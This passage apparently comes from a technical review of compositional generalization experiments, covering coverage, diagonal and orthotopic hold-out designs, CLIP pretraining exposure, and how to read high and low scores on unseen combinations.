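Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, measured such a curve with the SQOOP data set. Each picture shows five letters or digits placed at random, and each question asks whether one symbol is left of, right of, above or below another. The two factors are the first and second symbols in the question, which are always different and come from a set of 36.

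For each first symbol, the researchers drew k of the 35 possible partners at random, trained on those pairs and tested on the rest. Every training set had about a million examples, so a smaller k meant more pictures per question. The table shows the error rate on unseen pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

| Partners per symbol (k) | Coverage | Errors, MAC | Errors, modular network with learned attention |
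|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 6% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 18 | 51% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

MAC is a general network for reasoning about pictures. The modular network has three small modules and learns which words of the question each module should use. Which network does better changes between k = 1 and k = 2, so a comparison at a single k could have favoured either one. Results also varied a lot between training runs. At k = 1, MAC had an error rate of only about 0.5% in three of fifteen runs.

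A third network, NMN-Tree, solved every version, including k = 1. The researchers fixed its layout by hand so that two modules can each find one symbol and the third can compare their positions. With k = 1, training covers only 36 pairs, too few to connect the 72 values, so an additive model couldn't infer the unseen pairs. NMN-Tree has an advantage over such a model because it uses the same code for the letter A whether A comes first or second in the question. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same three modules in a chain, the network did barely better than guessing at k = 1 and still failed badly at k = 18.

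### Diagonal designs with different coverage

Uselis and colleagues measured how results in diagonal designs change with the number of combinations seen in training. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from random weights on several image collections. Their simplest setting was n = 3 and k = 2, a three-by-three grid with one diagonal held out.

Accuracy on seen combinations was close to 100% in every collection, but accuracy on unseen combinations depended on the factor. For coloured handwritten digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 points to about 22%. This is below the one third expected from guessing, as would be expected if the network used the colour to rule out the digit it had never seen in that colour. In every collection, though, accuracy on at least one factor stayed fairly high. The smallest drop was 3 points, for the orientation of abstract shapes. On Shapes3D,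 a collection of rendered solids in a coloured room, accuracy on the object's colour fell by 17 points.

The main score in these experiments is the average of the accuracies for the two factors, so it can hide such differences. The next table shows this average for unseen combinations at three levels of coverage, each with 60,000 training pictures.

| Collection | Diagonals kept | Coverage | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
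|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 40% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 80% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| abstract shapes | 13 of 14 | 93% | 80.1% | 66.0% |

An average of 66.0% could mean an exact-match accuracy anywhere from 32% to 66%, while an average of 95.1% means one from about 90% to 95%. The curve is therefore hard to compare with Li's exact-match scores only at its low end.

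The table also shows that coverage alone doesn't determine the score. The ResNet did worse on abstract shapes when trained on 93% of the combinations than on digits when trained on 80%. Uselis and colleagues write that the transformer never generalized better than the ResNet, but the transformer scored five points higher on digits with four diagonals.

### More values or more coverage?

Uselis and colleagues raised the diversity of the training data in two ways. First, they kept n at its maximum and raised k. Second, they raised n while holding out a single diagonal, so that k = n − 1, and kept the total number of training pictures fixed. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose in both cases. They found the same pattern on MPI3D, which has photographs of real objects on a robot arm.

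They conclude from the second comparison that having more values helps. But k = n − 1 in that comparison, so as n rises from 3 to 10, coverage, which is (n − 1)/n, also rises from 67% to 90%, and the factors become less dependent. The comparison can't separate the effects of these three changes.

Uselis and colleagues also trained networks on many other pairs of n and k, and accuracy rose with n even when k stayed the same. With k = 2, raising n from 3 to 10 lowers coverage from 67% to 20%, makes the factors more dependent, and makes guessing less successful. Higher coverage and weaker dependence therefore can't explain the rise in accuracy, so these results are much better evidence that the number of values itself matters.

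Two other explanations remain. The number of seen combinations is nk, which grows from 6 to 20 in this example, so the network may benefit from more combinations rather than more values. And because the researchers spread the chosen values evenly over each factor's range, a larger n puts neighbouring sizes or orientations closer together, which could make it easier for the network to interpolate between them. Digits have no such order, so the second explanation applies less to their results.

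### More pictures of the same combinations

On the smallest grid, Uselis and colleagues also tested whether more training pictures would help. They used 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 pictures for Shapes3D and coloured digits, and up to 120,000 for two other datasets. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on seen ones. They conclude that more data of the same kind is not enough.

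They describe this experiment as using n = 3 and k = 1, which is a single diagonal. The factors are then fully confounded and more pictures can't help, so the experiment would not be evidence about whether more data helps in general.

Judging by the picture counts, the real setting was probably k = 2. Uselis and colleagues give 30,000 as the largest number of different pictures available for these combinations. On Shapes3D, fixing the size and colour of the object leaves 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 4 shapes and 15 orientations, which makes 6,000 pictures per cell. A single diagonal has three cells, so it has only 18,000 pictures. Two diagonals have 36,000, enough to supply the 30,000. The counts are nearly the same for the digits, since the underlying collection has about 6,000 training examples of each digit. The MPI3D version of the experiment is also labelled k = 2, and more pictures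 didn't help there either.

If k was 2, the result means more, because two of the three diagonals connect the grid. An additive model could then work out every unseen combination, but the networks failed to do so even with four times as many pictures. This is still the smallest grid, though, and each value was seen with only two partners. The dSprites result is also weaker than it looks, because dSprites has only 1,024 different pictures of a heart at a given size and orientation. Unless the researchers drew new ones, a training set of 120,000 pictures from six cells would contain each picture about twenty times.

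In the one comparison at high coverage, which used 13 of 14 diagonals of abstract shapes, the Vision Transformer scored 66.0% after training on 60,000 pictures and 57.3% after training on 120,000. But in experiments by del Río and colleagues, more pictures helped when there were many colours. So the claim that more data doesn't help is well supported only for training sets with few combinations.

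### What changes inside the network

To find out why accuracy rises with coverage, Uselis and colleagues examined the features of their trained networks. They made two main measurements.

For the first measurement, they froze the network and trained a new linear output layer on pictures of all combinations, including those the network had never seen. If this layer is accurate, the features contain the information it needs, even if the network's own output layer uses it poorly. The second measurement, R², shows how well the features of each picture can be approximated by adding one vector for each of its factor values. R² is 1 if the fit is perfect and 0 if the sum does no better than the overall average of the features.

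They describe three phases:

| Coverage | New output layer, trained on all combinations | Network's own answers on unseen combinations | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | below 80% | at chance | weak |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | 60% to 80% | emerging |
| above 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most collections | R² above 0.8 |

These phases come from comparing separate networks, each trained at its own coverage, rather than from following one network through training. The boundaries are rough, and one summary in the same paper starts the middle phase at 10% instead of 25%.

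In the middle phase, the features distinguish every colour and every shape perfectly, but the network's own output layer still gets many unseen combinations wrong. *Complexity Induction* similarly found that a new last layer corrected most of its network's errors. The features contain the information needed to identify a red square, but not in a form that an output layer trained on red circles and blue squares can use.

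The first phase is less informative than it seems. On grids with ten or fourteen values per factor, the only diagonal design with at most 10% coverage is a single diagonal, which fully confounds the factors. Only the collection with 60 animals and 60 backgrounds can include two or more diagonals and stay below 10%.

R² and accuracy rose together, and Uselis and colleagues suggest that the additive structure makes generalization possible. They prove that this structure is sufficient in an ideal case. But coverage changed in all of these comparisons, and it could have raised both R² and accuracy. A stronger test would compare networks at the same coverage and check whether those with a higher R² also do better on unseen combinations.

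All accuracies in this study are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used oracle selection over 100 passes through the data to give the networks the most favourable conditions. In Camposampiero and Barbiero's own two-factor experiments, checkpoints chosen by accuracy on seen combinations scored 9.3 points lower on average than the best checkpoint on the test set. If the difference is similar here, the 60% to 80% of the middle phase would be nearer 50% to 70% for someone who has no unseen combinations to choose with. Oracle selection makes the failures at low coverage more convincing, since even the best of 100 checkpoints failed.

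### Image generators

Jeong and colleagues measured the same kind of curve for diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They used three ten-by-ten grids:

- the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube;
- the number of spheres, from one to ten, and their shared colour;
- the direction of a second sphere from a brown one, and the second sphere's colour.

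The training sets left out between zero and eight diagonals, so they covered 100%, 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the combinations, and they contained 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 pictures. The models received each factor value as a separate code instead of in a sentence, so misunderstood text couldn't cause errors. The models generated 50 pictures for each combination, and separately trained classifiers checked whether both values were right. These classifiers were almost 100% accurate on real pictures that had gone through the generator's image compression, so classifier errors are unlikely to explain the results.

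On seen combinations, the models were consistently good at the two colours and at direction with colour. They were worse and less consistent at counting, though their counting improved with more pictures. Large numbers of objects are hard to draw. In a simpler experiment with 10,000 pictures, an older type of diffusion model drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time.

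Accuracy on unseen combinations fell in all three tasks as the researchers held out more diagonals, least for the two colours and most for direction. Unlike with the three-by-three grids, more pictures helped in every task, but they didn't remove the decline. With the older type of model, accuracy dropped sharply once more than half the combinations were missing.

With half of the diagonals missing, the models tended to confuse similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and to draw one sphere too many or too few. Their errors in direction followed no clear pattern. Jeong and colleagues conclude that colours are easiest to recombine, followed by counts and then directions.

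The way they chose the diagonals complicates this ranking, because the points on this curve differ in the kind of combination tested as well as in coverage. The removed diagonals were always neighbours, starting with the first, which on the two-colour grid contains the same-colour pairs. Same-colour pairs therefore make up the whole test when one diagonal is missing, but only an eighth of it when eight are missing.

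Neighbouring diagonals also leave wide gaps in the counts and directions. With five removed, red spheres appear in training only in groups of two to six, so the model is tested on one red sphere or on seven to ten. Orange spheres appear in training alone or in groups of seven to ten, and the model is tested on two to six. The average therefore mixes extrapolation for some colours with interpolation for others. For direction, every colour is missing from five neighbouring sectors, about half of the circle. The two-colour grid has no comparable gap, which may partly explain why it looks easier. Randomly ordering the values before drawing the diagonals would show how much of the ranking stays the same.

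Jeong and colleagues also tried to make the task easier by restricting objects to fixed positions on a circle. Counts and directions became somewhat more accurate on unseen combinations, but once about half of the diagonals were missing, colours became less accurate, and the share of fully correct pictures hardly changed. In a more realistic version with pairs of everyday objects, such as a dog and a bench, accuracy again fell each time more combinations were held out. The models often drew only one of the two objects.

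### Three factors can make the test easier

With three factors, the grid becomes a cube, and there are several ways to extend the diagonal. One is to number the values of each factor from 0 to n − 1 and hold out every triple (i, j, l) for which i + j + l is divisible by n. Unlike the two-factor design, this leaves every pair of values in the training set, though every value still appears equally often.

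For any value i of the first factor and value j of the second, exactly one value l of the third makes i + j + l divisible by n. The hold-out therefore removes one of the n triples that contain this pair and keeps the other n − 1. The same is true of the other two pairs of factors.

In a cube with three colours, three shapes and three sizes, this design removes 9 of 27 triples. For example, small red squares are held out, but the training set still includes medium and large ones. Suppose a network has learned each of the nine pairs of colour and shape, such as "red square", as a single unit. Each pair appears in training in two of the three sizes, so the network only has to combine a familiar pair with a familiar size. It can pass the test without having separated colour from shape, and it would fail on a red square if it had never seen one in any size. A high score on this design therefore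 shows only that the model can build triples from pairs it has already seen.

To test whether a model can combine a colour and a shape it has not seen together, the experimenter must hold out that pair in every size. This means removing every triple where i + j is divisible by n, whatever the value of l.

### Holding out corners of any depth

Camposampiero and Barbiero turn this difference into an adjustable setting. Their compositional similarity index, c, is the number of values that the most unusual test combinations share with the closest training combination. With I factors:

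- c = 0 means that some test combinations contain only unseen values;
- c = 1 means that some of them share just one value with any training combination, so a model can't rely on familiar pairs;
- from c = 2 to c = I − 1, familiar pairs or larger groups can help;
- c = I is an in-distribution test.

They build the split, which they call orthotopic after the word for a box in any number of dimensions, as follows:

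1. Order the values of each factor and choose a threshold. Call values at or above it high and the others low.
2. List all sets of c + 1 factors.
3. For each set, remove every combination from training in which all c + 1 of those factors have high values.
4. Test on everything removed.

The training set then contains exactly the combinations with at most c high values. A test combination with h high values differs from the closest training combination in h − c values, so it shares I − h + c of its I values with that combination. If all its values are high, it shares c.

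The main practical advantage of an orthotopic split is that it needs only one model to test all pairs of factors. Holding out one pair at a time takes a separate model for each pair, or ten models for five factors.

#### Results from over 5,000 models

Camposampiero and Barbiero trained more than 5,000 models on six image collections, chose checkpoints by accuracy on seen combinations, and scored the models by exact-match accuracy. No model generalized properly at c = 0, and almost every model was perfect in-distribution. In between, accuracy mostly rose with c. The contrast was especially clear on dSprites and Shapes3D, where most models got close to 100% at c = 2 and above but struggled at c = 1. Testing only at c = 2 would have made the problem look solved. Training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't change the overall pattern.

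They attribute the effect of c entirely to the similarity between training and test combinations, because they kept the amount of training data fixed at about 60% of each collection. (One passage gives 60% as the share of excluded pairs, but their list of thresholds fits 60% for training. On Shapes3D with c = 1, the training share is 57%.) However, this doesn't control how often each value occurs. On Shapes3D with c = 1, a high floor colour appears in 28% of its possible combinations during training and a low one in 70%. With c = 4, the shares are 53% and 100%. The test consists mainly of combinations with several high values, so part of the difficulty at c = 1 may come from those values being rarer in training.

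Models scored 11.6 points lower on average on orthotopic splits than on splits that held out combinations of just two factors. This comparison has similar complications, because the two-factor splits removed only 10% of the data and models had to name only two factors instead of up to six, which leaves fewer chances for errors to compound.

Architecture also mattered at a fixed split. One experiment compared three versions of ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50. The first used one network for all factors, the second had a separate first layer for each factor, and the third had a separate network for each factor.

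| Collection | Shared network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN (drawn shapes) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR (rendered solids) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| MPI3D (photographs) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |

This agrees with Li's finding that networks with shared layers do worse on unseen combinations. Li's separate networks were narrower than the shared one, while the separate networks here had 300% to 600% more parameters, so size alone is unlikely to explain both results. Separate first layers added only 6% to 16% more parameters and achieved much of the gain.

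### Which pairs a robot has seen

The index c depends only on the closest training combination. For three factors, a finer measure is how many of a test triple's three value pairs occur in training, even if in different triples. Wang and colleagues use this count in their robot study. The next table compares several designs on a cube with four values per factor. For the corner splits, two of each factor's four values are high.

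| Training set | Training triples | Test triples | Pairs seen, per test triple | Values shared with closest training triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only triples (i, i, i) | 4 | 60 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| corner split, c = 1 | 32 | 32 | 0 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| corner split, c = 2 | 56 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| all but i + j + l divisible by 4 | 48 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| only i + j + l divisible by 4 | 16 | 48 | 3 | 2 |

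The last two rows swap the training and test sets. The 16 triples that a diagonal hold-out would remove contain every pair exactly once, so they can serve as a small training set that still covers all pairs.

A simulated robot arm has to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Wang and colleagues trained policies (networks that choose the robot's movements) on different sets of these tasks. Each set covered every value, and the total number of demonstrations was fixed. Success on unseen tasks levelled off at around 16 training tasks. With only objects and containers, it levelled off at about 8 of the 16 possible tasks. An additive model needs at least 10 tasks with all three factors and 7 with two.

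The training loss shows why accuracy on seen tasks reveals so little about this. For three of the policies:

| Training tasks | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

Loss on seen tasks hardly changed, while loss on unseen tasks fell by more than three quarters.

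Wang and colleagues compared unseen tasks while keeping the training set fixed. Tasks with more familiar pairs generally succeeded more often, especially with 12 or fewer training tasks. The number of training tasks was the same for all the tasks compared, so the results also depend on which combinations the training set contains.

This is why their 16-task set includes every pair of factor values exactly once, which is called an orthogonal design. Policies trained on it succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the 48 unseen tasks, while policies trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of attempts across all 64. When the total number of demonstrations was small, policies trained on the 16 tasks did better than those trained on all 64, presumably because each task had four times as many demonstrations.

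In this set, knowing one factor doesn't help predict any other single factor, although coverage is only 25%. A two-factor diagonal design with the same coverage would have 2 bits of mutual information. The object and the container together still determine the button in every training task, which leaves a shortcut. A policy that used this shortcut and ignored the button instruction would fail on every unseen task, so the policies evidently learned to use the instruction. However, as in the three-dimensional diagonal hold-out, every pair of values had appeared in training, so the 78.2% doesn't show what the robot would do with an object and a container that had never occurred together.

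In a harder case, the policy was trained on only the four tasks (0, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 3), where the object determines both the container and the button. Its success rate on the other 60 tasks was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success rose to 54.7%. Training from scratch on the same total amount of data did much worse. They conclude that the policy had already learned the movements and lacked only the ability to select them from a new instruction. That is plausible, but the fine-tuning covered every task, so the 54.7% doesn't measure systematic generalization. Fine-tuning on the 16-task set, which leaves most tasks unseen, showed a similar trend.

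Evidence from human demonstrations is still limited. In a version with three objects, three containers and three target stations, policies trained on 9 of the 27 tasks succeeded on 11.7% of attempts at those 9 tasks and 13.0% of attempts at the other 18. With success rates this low, the lack of a gap is only weak evidence that the policies generalize.

Some pairs also matter more than others. In another task, the robot first puts one object into a container of its choice and then puts a second object into a named container. The two containers must differ, so the right first move depends on both the first object and the container named for the second. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of different pairs of first object and named container from 12 to 9, 6 and 4. Success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot more often put the first object into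 the container reserved for the second.

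## What a high or a low score allows one to conclude

Researchers often read a high score on unseen combinations as evidence that a model can recombine what it knows. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model answers correctly on the held-out combinations.
2. Those combinations were new to the model, not just missing from the last stage of its training.
3. The behaviour that the test requires was new as well.
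4. The model couldn't have produced that behaviour without combining what it had learned about separate values.

A high score shows only that a model did well on the held-out combinations. How strongly it is evidence that the model can generalize to unseen combinations depends on how often models without that ability would pass. If 90% of models with the ability pass and 30% of those without it do, a pass triples the odds that a model has it. If the held-out combinations leaked into pretraining and 80% of models without the ability therefore pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

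### Was the combination new to the model?

Held-out combinations are certain to be new to a network only if it starts from random weights and trains on the seen cells alone. A pretrained model may already have been trained on some of them, because the experimenter controls only the fine-tuning. Uselis and colleagues froze four pretrained image models and trained small classifiers on their features, using only the seen cells of a grid. On unseen cells, all four did better than a ResNet-50 trained from random weights, and all four improved as training covered more of the grid. Their advantage could come from better features in general or from pretraining on some of the held-out combinations.

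#### Searching the pretraining data

When the pretraining data are public, researchers can search them. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match pictures with captions, in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They counted an object as present in a training example if it appeared in the caption and an image tagger found it in the picture. They then took test items from two standard collections of captioned photographs and kept those whose objects had all occurred in training, but never all in the same example.

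CLIP then had to find the right picture for a caption. Depending on the training set, 17 to 44% of the test items counted as new combinations. The right picture was among CLIP's first ten choices about as often for these items as for the others. Success rose with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. One rare object lowers this mean a lot. If one object occurs a million times and another a hundred times, the mean is √(1,000,000 · 100) = 10,000. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns about each object separately and that the rarest one limits its performance.

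This result favors CLIP, but the definition of "new" is broad. A photograph of a dog, a bench and an umbrella counts as new even if training included every pair of the three, as can also happen in a three-factor diagonal hold-out. When CLIP was tested on finding a caption for a picture, 89 to 98% of the items counted as new, largely because pictures contain so many background objects. A model may also find the right picture by recognizing only one of the objects in the caption.

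Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a clear cost for unfamiliar pairs. They measured familiarity by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm that also appears in the formula for mutual information:

pmi(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high if two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Qu and Xie computed it for pairs drawn from 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M. An image generator then drew 200,000 of these pairs, and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to name one of the two things in each image. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8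 points).

An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would also lower accuracy. Qu and Xie's second experiment avoids much of this problem by pasting a small picture of another object onto real photographs. Accuracy on the main object fell by up to 10 points when the two objects rarely occur together.

The two studies are compatible, because CLIP can often handle pairs that were absent from its training data and still do better on pairs that appeared there often. A lenient measure, such as whether the right picture is among the first ten results, can easily fail to show this difference.

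#### Benchmarks that reward familiarity

Exposure can also distort comparisons between models. One part of the ARO benchmark shows a picture with two captions, one correct and one with the attributes of two objects swapped. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues) checked which attribute-object pairs also occur in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs often used for fine-tuning. The correct captions overlapped with COCO 79.8% of the time, and the swapped ones 41.8%.

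If these figures are shares of captions, a model could get 50% + (79.8% − 41.8%)/2 = 69% right by choosing the caption with a familiar pair and guessing when both or neither have one. Only 1.2% of the items had no overlap with COCO. When Peng and colleagues kept only items where all or none of the pairs overlapped, the ranking of the methods changed.

The problem probably extends beyond ARO. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) names five benchmarks that draw images from COCO or Visual Genome, a related collection. In its comparison across 16 benchmarks, the best methods all involved fine-tuning on COCO. They averaged 56 to 58%, compared with 52% for the original CLIP, and familiarity with COCO may explain part of that gain.

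#### Invented words

In language tasks, pretraining can expose a model to the held-out words. SCAN keeps "jump" out of longer training commands, but the word appears in many sentences of the web text used for pretraining. An experimenter can replace the held-out words with invented ones. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that this made the accuracy of pretrained models drop drastically, while models without pretraining did about as well as before.

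This drop may overstate the effect of earlier exposure. Invented words are also harder for a pretrained model to process because it learned nothing about them in pretraining. Testing these words in positions familiar from fine-tuning would show how much of the drop comes from the words themselves. The effect also depends on the task. In *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024), where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, invented words didn't change the results.

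### Was the required behaviour new?

A new combination can require a behaviour the model has already learned. For example, "sort the letters, then keep the vowels" and "keep the vowels, then sort the letters" always give the same result. A model that has learned the first as a single unit can carry out the second if it treats the two instructions alike.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call this composition equivalence. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings. Direct models learned only the final result, while step-by-step models also learned to write out the intermediate results. There were two sets of functions:

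- six random lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter with another, so that different sequences almost never do the same thing;
- six ordinary string functions, such as sorting or keeping the vowels, where many sequences do the same thing for some or all strings.

With a random 80/20 split of the lookup-table sequences, direct models got 0% of the new sequences right at every length from two to six. On new strings with familiar sequences, they got 90 to 100% right. Adding a function that does nothing made direct models almost perfect on new sequences. "Table A, nothing, table B" has the same effect as "nothing, table A, table B", so training now included most of the required behaviours. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect with or without this function.

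An undetermined target can't explain the 0%, at least for sequences of two tables. Write A∘D for "apply D, then A". If training includes A∘C, B∘C and B∘D, then

A∘D = (A∘C) ∘ (B∘C)⁻¹ ∘ (B∘D),

where ⁻¹ means undoing a sequence. B and C cancel, just as circle and green cancel in the alternating sum for red squares. The direct models had enough information but didn't use it. The scoring was strict, however, because one wrong letter out of six made the whole answer wrong.

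#### How much overlap counts?

To decide when two sequences of string functions do the same thing, Pruthi and colleagues ran all sequences on 1,000 random strings and linked any two whose outputs matched often enough. Sequences linked directly or through others formed a group. The table shows direct models' accuracy on new sequences when none or all of the test groups also occurred in training.

| Matching outputs needed for a link | Accuracy, no groups shared | Accuracy, all groups shared |
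|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At the 95% threshold, a test sequence can match a training sequence on nine strings out of ten and still count as different. Pruthi and colleagues therefore attribute the 84% to overlaps that this threshold misses and prefer the 1% threshold.

That choice groups together sequences that disagree on almost every string, so keeping the groups apart removes a lot of related training material along with the true duplicates. A cleaner check would score only the test strings for which no training sequence gives the correct output, because a model that only reuses behaviours from training would get all of them wrong.

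#### Module coverage

Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, which is how evenly the functions appear in each position and next to each other. For positions, they measure the shift between training and test by

D_pos = (1/k) · Σⱼ Σ_f P_test(f at j) · log( P_test(f at j) / P_train(f at j) ),

where k is the length of the sequence, j a position and f a function. The measure is 0 if every function is equally common in each position in both sets. An even diagonal design with the first function as rows and the second as columns has D_pos = 0.

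As D_pos grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster with the string functions. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that equivalent sequences encourage. A model that passes a random split may therefore still fail when a familiar function appears in an unusual position.

#### A test with real programs

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether equivalence matters for larger models by fine-tuning Llama 3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several programs for each problem. They varied how many test problems also had programs in the fine-tuning data and kept the number of examples constant. Accuracy rose substantially when fine-tuning included other solutions to the same problems, but only minimally when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings gave the same pattern, so the model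 wasn't just recognizing names.

Solutions to the same problem may also share typical inputs and outputs, which would help a model even if it had learned nothing about what the programs do. Pruthi and colleagues couldn't control the length or structure of real programs, and they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

Grids where the model names the value of every factor don't have this problem, because each cell has its own correct answer. But the problem can occur when several cells share an answer. If the task is to add two numbers, for example, 2 + 5 may be missing from training while 3 + 4, which has the same answer, is included.

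### Did the task require recombination?

A model can pass a grid test without combining information about the factors. If each input shows a garment on the left and a digit on the right, one classifier can receive only the left half and another only the right half. Together they can classify every unseen combination correctly, although neither has any information about the other's factor. Li's separate networks are similar, except that each receives the whole input.

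A high score meets Li's definition of systematic generalization, and it is enough for someone who only needs correct labels. It shows that each classifier ignores the irrelevant factor, but not that the system represents a red square as composed of red and square, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about.

Putting two objects in the picture makes the test harder, because a list of the properties present (red, blue, square, circle) no longer determines which colour belongs to which shape. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained CLIP-style models from random weights on scenes with up to two objects and varied the share of possible objects in the training data (the coverage) from 10% to 90%. The models easily recognized the separate properties of new objects even at low coverage, but needed much more coverage to recognize the objects themselves. As coverage increased, accuracy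 on whole objects rose from near the level that a list of properties alone would allow to almost perfect.

The test can also require an answer that depends on both factors, such as the sum of two numbers. Two classifiers that never exchange information can't produce such an answer.

A high score on a two-factor grid does not show whether a model can generalize to deeper nesting, because the grid has no nesting, no order and no way to build anything longer than the training examples. A grid of colours and shapes has no equivalent of "The dog that chased the cat that ate the fish", which uses the same construction twice. *COGS* (2020) tests familiar words in new roles separately from new sentence structures, and found that models generalized poorly to deeper nesting.

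Results may not carry over even between tests meant to measure the same ability. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* ranked six modelling approaches on 18 splits of four data sets, all designed to test compositional generalization, and the rankings differed between data sets. Whether two data sets shared a source generally predicted the ranking better than whether they shared a definition of compositionality.

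### What a low score can mean

Low scores have their own alternative explanations, most of which an experimenter can check.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model recognizes one factor poorly. | Its accuracy on that factor is low on seen combinations too. |
| The output can't name the combination. | A new output layer on the frozen network corrects the errors. |
| The training data don't determine the answer. | The training grid isn't connected. |
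| The model has learned that the combination doesn't occur. | Most wrong answers are seen combinations, and accuracy may be below chance. |

#### Recognition errors

Small recognition errors add up when a test combines many parts, just as they do in exact-match accuracy over several factors. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, separate such errors from trouble with combining. They give a model a picture with a detailed caption, and for each part of the caption a version in which only that part is wrong. The model passes if it prefers the true caption to all the false ones. In the comparison test, they split the caption into short statements, each with its own false version, and the model must get all of them right. Then

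Δ = pass rate with short statements − pass rate with the full caption.

For captions with objects, attributes and relations, Δ was between 0.8 and 5.3 points for six of seven models. The seventh, CE-CLIP, did 5.7 points better with full captions. For other kinds of captions, Δ varied more widely, reaching 17.6 points. In tests of attributes, each additional attribute lowered scores by 2.4 to 4.1 points, even in models that did better with full captions.

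Combining therefore explains only part of the failure on long captions. Gandhi and colleagues didn't control which combinations appeared in the models' pretraining data, so their Δ doesn't measure the gap between seen and unseen combinations. Their comparison would be easy to add to a diagonal test.

#### Output errors

A low score may also occur when the network contains the needed information but its output uses it badly. CLIP matches pictures with text by comparing a list of numbers for the picture with one for the caption, and it often matches attributes to the wrong objects. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a linear transformation of one of the two lists raised accuracy on rendered scenes from 58% to 95% without changing CLIP itself. That experiment tested matching attributes to objects rather than generalization to unseen combinations,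 but a low score on either could have this cause.

#### Learned exclusions in real pictures

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found signs of a learned exclusion outside toy images. The two factors were the kind of object and the style of image. They trained CLIP models from random weights on photographs and several styles of drawing, then tested them on sketches of objects that had appeared in training only in other styles.

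| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| the same, plus sketches of other objects among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| the same, plus sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| all styles, including sketches of the test objects | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of some objects made the models slightly worse at recognizing sketches of the others than training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models learned to label every sketch as one of the objects sketched in training. When the training sketches showed only objects that were never possible answers, that shortcut couldn't lead to a wrong answer, and accuracy rose by 8.8 points. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, so differences in the drawings may have contributed to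 the gain. The last row shows that sketches were hard even with full exposure, so a score of 28.1% isn't a fall from 100%.

#### Hard tasks and unlucky training sets

Some tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with the particular model. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts examine two tasks from COGS, one that models generally solve and one on which no model at the time had made any progress. They argue that the difference reflects deep properties of the tasks. A low average over a whole benchmark can hide this kind of difference between tasks.

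A low score can also result from the training data rather than the architecture. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reports that the original CLIP's way of matching properties to objects doesn't generalize to unseen combinations, but models of the same type did generalize after training on enough combinations. If an experimenter has ruled out the causes in the table, a low score supports the narrower conclusion that this model, trained on these combinations, didn't learn to recombine these factors.

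### Measuring the representation

Since a score leaves so many explanations open, some researchers look inside the model instead. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a network's features must look like if generalization succeeds. They keep the features fixed, train a linear classifier on some of the combinations, and require three things:

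- **divisibility:** the classifier is able to output every combination;
- **transferability:** it labels all combinations correctly, whichever permitted training set it learned from;
- **stability:** it gives the same probabilities for each factor, whichever permitted training set it learned from.

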